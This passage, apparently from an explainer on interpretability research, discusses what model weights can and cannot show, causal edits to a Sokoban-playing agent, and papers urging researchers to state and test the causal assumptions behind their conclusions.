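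Evidence from the weights doesn't depend on which edits were chosen. The weights can show whether later layers can read an edited value, and in Sokoban they revealed connections through which paths suppress each other. Ahmad and colleagues used weights to predict which components would respond most strongly to a change in the signal, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in four models. But knowing all the weights doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues had every weight of the XOR network and still found thousands of explanations.

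Some recent papers ask researchers to state these assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends specifying the exact quantity that a method is meant to estimate. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal conclusions require. A second audit of 30 papers found the same gap. Lin and Liu propose that researchers list those assumptions, test at least one and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false.

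For the Sokoban edits, one such assumption is that the edited readings also occur in ordinary play. If they don't, the edits still show that researchers can control the agent's route, but they are weaker evidence of how the agent normally chooses one.
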